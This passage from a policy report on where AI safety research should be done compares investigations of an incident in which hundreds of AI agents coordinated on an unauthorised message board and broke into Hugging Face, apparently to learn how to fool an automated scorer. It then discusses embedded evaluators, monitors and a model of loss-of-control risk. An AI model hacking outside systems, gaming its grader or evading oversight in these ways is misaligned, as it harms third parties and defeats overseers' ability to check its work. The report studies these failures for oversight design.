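| Investigators | Company staff, with advice from the security firm CrowdStrike and others | Two METR researchers and Greenblatt, who spent six days at OpenAI |
| Period | May to July | 26 June to 13 July, but mostly the last week |
| Evidence | The company's own records | About 1,300 agent transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files, all from OpenAI |
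| Control over the text | OpenAI | The investigators, but OpenAI could remove any non-public information |
| Main contribution | Missed warnings, the company's response and its plans | How many agents took part, how they cooperated and why |

The outside report found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The public had previously thought that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

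The reports also differ on the motive. OpenAI wrote that the agents thought Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test they were taking. METR and Redwood found that the agents had worked out days earlier how to produce the answers. The agents believed that an automated scorer would reject those answers because they hadn't reached them in the intended way, and they attacked mainly to learn how to fool it. Hiding the answers better would do little to prevent another attack if the agents already had them. Stopping agents from tampering with the evidence about their own work would address the motive that METR and Redwood found.

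But the most embarrassing facts about OpenAI came from its own disclosures. It reported that agents had started leaving each other messages in May. In late June, an alert led staff to an earlier break-in by agents taking the same test, and the staff decided that the test could continue. The company paused such tests in early July and restarted them the day before the attack began. OpenAI conceded that some of the early signs could have led it to act sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also found evidence that its training may have inadvertently contributed to the behaviour.

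METR and Redwood said little about these failures because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the events in May, the company's own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI (2026) says its Safety and Security Committee oversaw the company's review, but no independent party has published a judgement on whether the company's response was good enough. OpenAI influenced the outside report more by choosing its scope than it would have by removing a few sentences.

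OpenAI did limit what the investigators could publish. It allowed them to quote 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, although their private report had quoted over 100. The investigators paraphrased some of the others, and said that their report noted anything else OpenAI had removed that was important to their conclusions. They also admitted that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of their wording, but they stood by their conclusions.

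METR estimated that it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. The investigators had too many transcripts to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Checking a sample with another company's model would have been a sensible precaution, if OpenAI had allowed it.

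The two accounts are therefore less independent than they look, because both relied on OpenAI's records and the outsiders' work informed the company's report. Even where they agree, they could share the same gaps. Hugging Face's July report is a better check because it used evidence from Hugging Face's own systems. Forlini noted that it was also more technical than OpenAI's, which left out the exact instructions to the agents and the messages between them that OpenAI's staff had already shown at a security conference.

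The outsiders improved the evidence. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice after they asked how it had selected the data and what was missing. According to The Decoder, METR has since said that investigators would need to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents to conduct a full investigation. Ideally, they could also find out what happens when developers leave out parts of that data.

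### Independence by permission

A larger project at Meta had similar weaknesses. For the 2020 US election, Meta let outside academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected people's politics. They took no money from Meta and had the final say over their main papers, which is more control than OpenAI gave METR. But Meta's staff handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, a professor the project had invited as an observer, found the research rigorous but described the arrangement as "independence by permission".

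In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues showed why control over the data mattered. Meta had made emergency changes to its news feed during an experiment that compared the usual feed with a simple chronological one. The changes reduced misinformation in the usual feed, so it may have looked better than it would have at other times. Even if the experiment was honest and careful, it could have misled readers about how Facebook normally worked.

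The right to publish is therefore less useful if outsiders can't find out how a company produced their data. Funders of joint studies should ask for a record of every relevant change made to the product during the study.

### Companies testing each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and they published separate reports that August. Each company gave the other access through its ordinary programming interface, with some safeguards relaxed. This access let them measure how the models behaved, but not investigate how training had caused the behaviour.

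Each company reported some findings that favored the other's models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were as well aligned as its own models or better overall in simulated tests, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more often but made more mistakes. Comparing the two companies' models made the trade-off between caution and usefulness clearer than either company's usual report on its own models would have.

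Developers may have used their own tests while building their models, which gives the models an advantage on those tests. Having a rival test the models shows which results hold up on unfamiliar tests. Rivals also have a motive to find faults, although two companies that expect to test each other again may soften their criticism.

This exercise provides little evidence about whether company researchers do better work than independent ones, because both teams worked for companies. An independent group with the same access and enough money could have run similar tests on both sets of models. It could also have included a third company without its agreement, if that company sold access to its models and its terms allowed testing.

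### Why the better setting is still unknown

Companies and independent researchers often choose different problems, so comparing their success rates can be unfair. A company team might find and fix a fault in its newest model within a month, while an academic might spend three years trying to develop a way to prove that a model is safe, and fail. The academic's project could still have been the better one to fund if nobody else would have attempted it.

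Unpublished work makes the comparison harder. Suppose a company and a university each finish 100 studies, with the same range of quality. If the company publishes its best 20 and the university publishes its best 80, the average company paper will look better, even though the two did equally good research.

Researchers also move between company and independent research. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined the British institute and then Resolution. We would learn little about where he developed his skills by crediting each paper to his employer at the time. If companies hire the best academics just after their first successes, company papers will look better even if the companies do nothing to improve the research.

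### A more informative study

A training programme could remove much of this uncertainty by drawing lots. It would recruit people who are willing to work in any of three places and assign them at random:

1. at a frontier AI company;
2. at an independent organisation with the same model access as the company's researchers;
3. at an independent organisation with only publicly available models.

Existing studies don't separate the effect of working for a company from the effect of better access. A study could do so with three groups: company researchers, independent researchers with the same access, and independent researchers with less access. Everyone would choose from the same list of research questions and have the same salary, computing budget and time. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of working for a company, and comparing the two independent groups would show the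 effect of better access.

The organisers would register every project at the start. Another team would then repeat the main experiments, and reviewers would rate the importance of each result without knowing who had produced it. They would also record whether each conclusion was favourable to the company whose model it concerned. After two years, the organisers would check whether any developer had used the work.

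The study would have to be fairly large. If 60% of results held up in one group and 80% in another, detecting that difference four times out of five, by the usual statistical standard, would take about 80 projects in each group, or 240 across the three groups. At $50,000 for each project and $10,000 to repeat it, the study would cost $14.4 million. The largest funders could afford that, but a programme with 100 places at a time would need three cohorts.

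Companies would have to give outsiders equal access, and they might refuse. Reviewers would sometimes guess where a result came from. Short projects by newcomers wouldn't reveal much about large teams of experienced staff, who do the work that is hardest to move outside a company.

A funder could start with a cheaper study, matching 80 company papers with 80 independent ones on the same topics and from the same years, and paying other teams to repeat their experiments. The study would include only experiments that work on open models. At $10,000 per paper, it would cost $1.6 million. It couldn't correct for unpublished studies or for differences between the researchers, but it would give funders evidence on whose published results hold up, instead of citation counts.

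## Choosing where a research project should be done

Nobody has shown whether companies or independent organisations do better safety research overall, so a funder has to choose project by project. Four questions help:

1. Does the project need access that only a company has?
2. Would a bad result cost that company money?
3. Would the company pay for the project anyway?
4. Must the company adopt the result for it to matter?

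If a project needs access that only a company has, or if its result is useless until a company adopts it, the researchers should work inside the company or closely with it. If a bad result would cost the company money, someone outside the company should control the conclusions, because the company's interests can affect what gets published. If the company would fund the project anyway, a grant adds little.

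### Four projects as an illustration

The answers in this table are only an illustration, and a real project could easily differ:

| Project | Company-only access? | Costly bad result? | Would the company pay? | Must it adopt the result? | Best place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new training method that makes models more honest | Not for early tests | No | Probably | Yes | Inside, perhaps after cheap outside tests |
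| A study of whether chatbots harm lonely users | Yes, for usage records | Yes | Probably not | Not always; regulators and doctors could act on it | A university |
| Mathematical work on alignment | No | No | Rarely | Not for years | An independent organisation |
| An assessment of whether an unreleased model is safe | Yes | Yes | For its own tests, but perhaps not for a critical outside one | Yes | An independent team working inside the company |

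Researchers can try a training method on small open models first, as the August 2026 study with AI agents did in its main tests. If the method works, an AI company has good reason to pay for expensive tests on its own models. Donors do more good by funding the early stage, or methods that improve safety but make the product less appealing.

Researchers studying lonely users could avoid the access problem by asking volunteers to share their chat histories. Volunteers may differ from other users, so the company's full records would be better evidence. But with volunteers' data, the company couldn't block an unwelcome result by withdrawing access to its records.

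Only the company has the unreleased model and only the company can delay its release, which are strong reasons to do the work inside. But a bad result could hold up a product worth billions of dollars, which is a strong reason not to let the company's staff write the conclusions. The funder can address both concerns by having outsiders work in the company's offices, on its models, while someone else pays their salaries and they decide what to publish.

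### Arrangements between inside and outside

Companies and outside researchers already share work in several ways. These are typical terms, and individual contracts vary:

| Arrangement | Who pays | Access | Who can publish | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company fellowship | The company | Staff mentors and computing power, but not always internal models | Usually the fellow, on a topic the company has approved | The company |
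| Access agreement | Often a donor for salaries; the company supplies the models | Whatever the contract lists | The outsiders, once the company has removed confidential details | Either side, within the contract |
| Legal protection for outside testers | The tester or a funder | Public products | The tester, usually after giving the company time to fix the fault | The company, unless the protection is in law |
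| Embedded evaluators | A donor, the company or a government | Internal systems, usually on the company's premises | Varies widely | Varies, and public terms may not say |

Fellowships at AI companies give less access to internal models than one might expect. When Anthropic launched its fellows programme in 2024, it offered outsiders a stipend, a computing budget and mentors from its staff, but it expected them to use open models and public interfaces. This is a good way to train people, but it gives them little independence, because the company approves the topics and many fellows would like a job there.

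Legal protection helps people who test products without permission. A researcher who tries to make a chatbot give dangerous advice may break the company's terms of use, and the company could close their account or sue. In 2024 several hundred people signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to punish good-faith testing. Such a promise costs a funder nothing and protects critics no company would invite in, but it doesn't give them access to unreleased models.

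Access agreements can let outside researchers study a company's internal models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR study their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The report states that, apart from exceptions it identifies, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Funders should ask for a statement like this so that readers can learn how much the redactions matter without the companies revealing any secrets.

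Outside reviewers can also improve a company's own documents. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report included an argument about the danger of AI automating research. METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to make the revisions METR had reviewed in the public report.

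### What Anthropic and OpenAI have put in place

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies have since started doing this, but on very different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-level access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms and adds that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first four assessors.

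| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Code, data, training results and models needed to test agreed claims | A handful of models, selected safety tests and many past transcripts |
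| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI selects the staff they can talk to, and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | OpenAI decides on any request for more access |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto; METR can publicly challenge its narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not simply because it is unfavourable | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

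METR's access at Anthropic comes close to what Amodei promised, but the other evaluators there have less. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, is in that tier, so readers should give less weight to its silence than to METR's.

OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two groups seem able to talk to staff (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist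 yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI may have met its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September, but not Altman's earlier promise.

Restricting conversations matters because staff can tell evaluators what is missing from the files. Apollo can suggest people to interview, but if anyone else approaches its team, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. It also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that.

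*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) argues that an independent investigation wouldn't let OpenAI decide so much of what assessors examine. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the criticism relies mostly on terms that OpenAI and the assessors published. For example, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

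A narrow assessment can still be useful. Apollo Research will test four specific claims, including whether training rewarded models for undermining human control and whether their reasoning would reveal such an attempt. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the assessment's limits in public as essential. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own monitors missed. Before 2026, outsiders could rarely study training this closely.

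A clean report should reassure people more when the evaluators had more access to the model. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious fault. If evaluators with full access would find it 80% of the time, a clean report reduces the chance of a fault to about 5%. If evaluators with limited access would find it only 40% of the time, the chance after a clean report is still 13%.

Nobody knows the real detection rates. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Good test scores may mean only that training taught the model to do well on the tests. This is a reason to value published evidence above an evaluator's overall verdict, since other researchers can check the evidence.

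Under one particularly good term, Transluce will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This exposes OpenAI only if it isn't generous with access. Transluce will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That helps with findings the public can't see, but the Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI.

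Some of the unclear terms could matter a lot. Transluce's announcement doesn't explain whether OpenAI can end the pilot early. The two organisations plan a broader assessment in 2027 but haven't finalised it, so Transluce has a reason to avoid annoying OpenAI during the pilot. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors also call for time to fix problems before publication. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could use, but if assessors find that a model is unsafe to release, the contract should set a short deadline for publishing that finding. Otherwise, the model could be on sale before the warning is published.

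### Who pays the evaluators

Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though it accepts computing power, equipment and a place to work. So, like METR, it needs other funding to pay its staff.

Anthropic is paying its other main evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year each, more than the $157 million Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team gave in 2025. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

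In its October update, Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it. Accenture has revenue of about $70 billion a year, so it would survive losing the contract, but the managers who run it might lose their jobs. Anthropic says pooled or government money would be better, but that neither is available yet. A donor could help create such a pool, and Anthropic's statement is a good reason to ask the company to contribute.

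A law could strengthen evaluators' position. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, support the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress that would license independent organisations to check whether companies' safety plans keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. They expect engineers, auditors and eventually insurers to compete for this work. Their claim that the public knows about the 2026 hacking incidents only because the companies disclosed them is wrong about Hugging Face, which reported the attack on its systems before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers.

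Financial auditing also has a weakness that AI evaluation could share. Companies usually choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor who is too strict may lose the client. Licensing helps only if the regulator punishes lenient work. A regulator could also assign evaluators to companies and collect the fees itself, so evaluators wouldn't have to compete for the companies' approval.

### Companies that sell safety tools and research

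Some for-profit firms sell safety tools or research without training frontier models. Their research is independent by the definition used here, but their customers may include frontier AI companies.

Goodfire sells interpretability tools. In April 2025 it announced a $50 million investment round that included Anthropic, so one of OpenAI's four assessors has taken money from OpenAI's main rival. Goodfire also has a commercial relationship with OpenAI to protect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to find faults during training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

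The best argument for such firms is that they have to make something customers find useful. A grantee can publish papers for years without helping anyone, but a company that buys a tool for finding faults in its models will stop paying if the tool doesn't find any. Revenue also lets a firm grow without waiting for donors, and investors can supply more money than most foundations would risk on one organisation.

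Market discipline works only when customers can tell whether the product works. A developer can quickly see whether a tool explains why a model keeps giving wrong answers, but can't easily tell whether it would catch a model that was deliberately hiding its aims, because the developer may never have knowingly encountered one. If two tools are equally good at everyday debugging but only one would catch deception, customers may buy the cheaper one.

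A firm will also tend to drop problems that have no buyers. Suppose it has ten researchers, and customers will pay for work on chatbot errors but not on deception by future models. Investors who expect a large return will want all ten on chatbot errors, even if the founders started the firm because they were worried about deception. The founders can resist for a while, but each new investment round makes that harder.

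A donor can deal with this by paying for a particular result instead of funding the whole firm. For example, it could pay two of the ten researchers to test the firm's tool on models that other researchers have secretly trained to deceive, and require the firm to publish the results.

Nonprofits can sell products or become companies later. Apollo Research, for example, now offers a monitoring product called Watcher. The most important precedent is OpenAI, which created a for-profit subsidiary two years after Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant. That subsidiary became a public benefit corporation in 2025. A grant contract can't prevent every such change, but it can require the grantee to keep donor-funded tools and data freely available.

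### Where a company should find more computing power

When a safety project belongs inside a company, it competes for computing power with other work. Gan built a mathematical model of whether extra computing for safety should come from customers or from capability research. In the model, a company divides its computing power among three uses:

x + s + i = 1

Here x is the share for capability research, s is the share for safety research, and i is the share for customers. At full speed, x is 50%, s is 5%, and i is 45%.

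The model covers a period in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the company's total computing power doubles every six months. Capability grows at the rate

growth = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

where F is the current level of capability, K is total computing power, and φ(F) is how productive research is with a model at that level. The exponent ε is 0.5 in the main example, so halving capability research's share slows progress by about 29%, not 50%.

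The danger in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Some of the risk builds up with each month at a given level of capability, and some comes from each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later risk. A regulator tries to minimise the total risk within two limits. Customers can lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the period, and no level of capability can arrive more than 12 months late.

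Suppose the company doubles safety research's share from 5% to 10% throughout the period. If the extra five points come from customers, the value of their services falls by about 6%, because the model calculates that value from the square root of the computing power behind them. If they come from capability research, the company finishes about 18 days later. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also prolongs exposure to the monthly risk and makes customers wait longer for better models.

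The choice depends mostly on how much of the computing power customers would get once capability research ends. If they would get more than 63.5%, finishing that research late would deprive them of a lot, so the extra computing power for safety should come from customers. Below 63.5%, taking some of it from capability research would mean a smaller loss. Customers' share would rise from 45% to 95% if they could use everything that capability research no longer needed, and would stay at 45% if they could use none of it.

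Gan also finds that the company should do most of the extra safety work early, relative to what customers receive, because early knowledge reduces more of the later risk. In the main example, taking computing power from customers in this way cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, and none of the tested rules that also slowed capability research lowered it by more than one further percentage point. If the starting chance is 25%, taking computing power from customers cuts it to 14%.

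The policy roughly halves the accumulated risk in both cases, even though the two results look different. If P is the probability of catastrophe, the total risk accumulated over the period is −ln(1 − P), which falls from about 1.39 to 0.71 in the first case and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second.

Several changes would favour taking computing power from capability research:

- **It already has a larger share.** Above about 64%, a cut causes so little delay that capability research becomes the cheaper source even if customers could use all the computing power it frees.
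- **Safety knowledge improves without much extra computing.** Slowing capability research then gives that progress more time.
- **Customers have already given up a lot.** Each further cut to their services hurts more than the last. If the limit on lost services rises from 11.5% to 34.5%, capability research is the cheaper source whatever customers could use later.

The first of these may already apply. Gan cites one frontier company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Those uses include safety research and internal use as well as capability research, but capability research would still be above 64% of the total unless the others took more than nine percentage points.

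The percentages are a poor forecast because the starting risks are assumptions and nobody has measured how much a given amount of computing improves safety. The model also includes only one company and uses the 12-month limit to represent its rivals. It assumes that a regulator can tell safety research from capability research, which is often difficult. Gan finds that committing to fixed shares in advance has little downside unless safety work also advances capabilities, so this difficulty could change the best policy as well as make it harder to enforce.

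The model is still useful for testing a company's excuses. A company that says more safety research would hurt its customers is assuming that the computing power has to come from what it uses to serve them. A funder or regulator can ask how much computing power goes to capability research, and how much of that customers could use if the research stopped.
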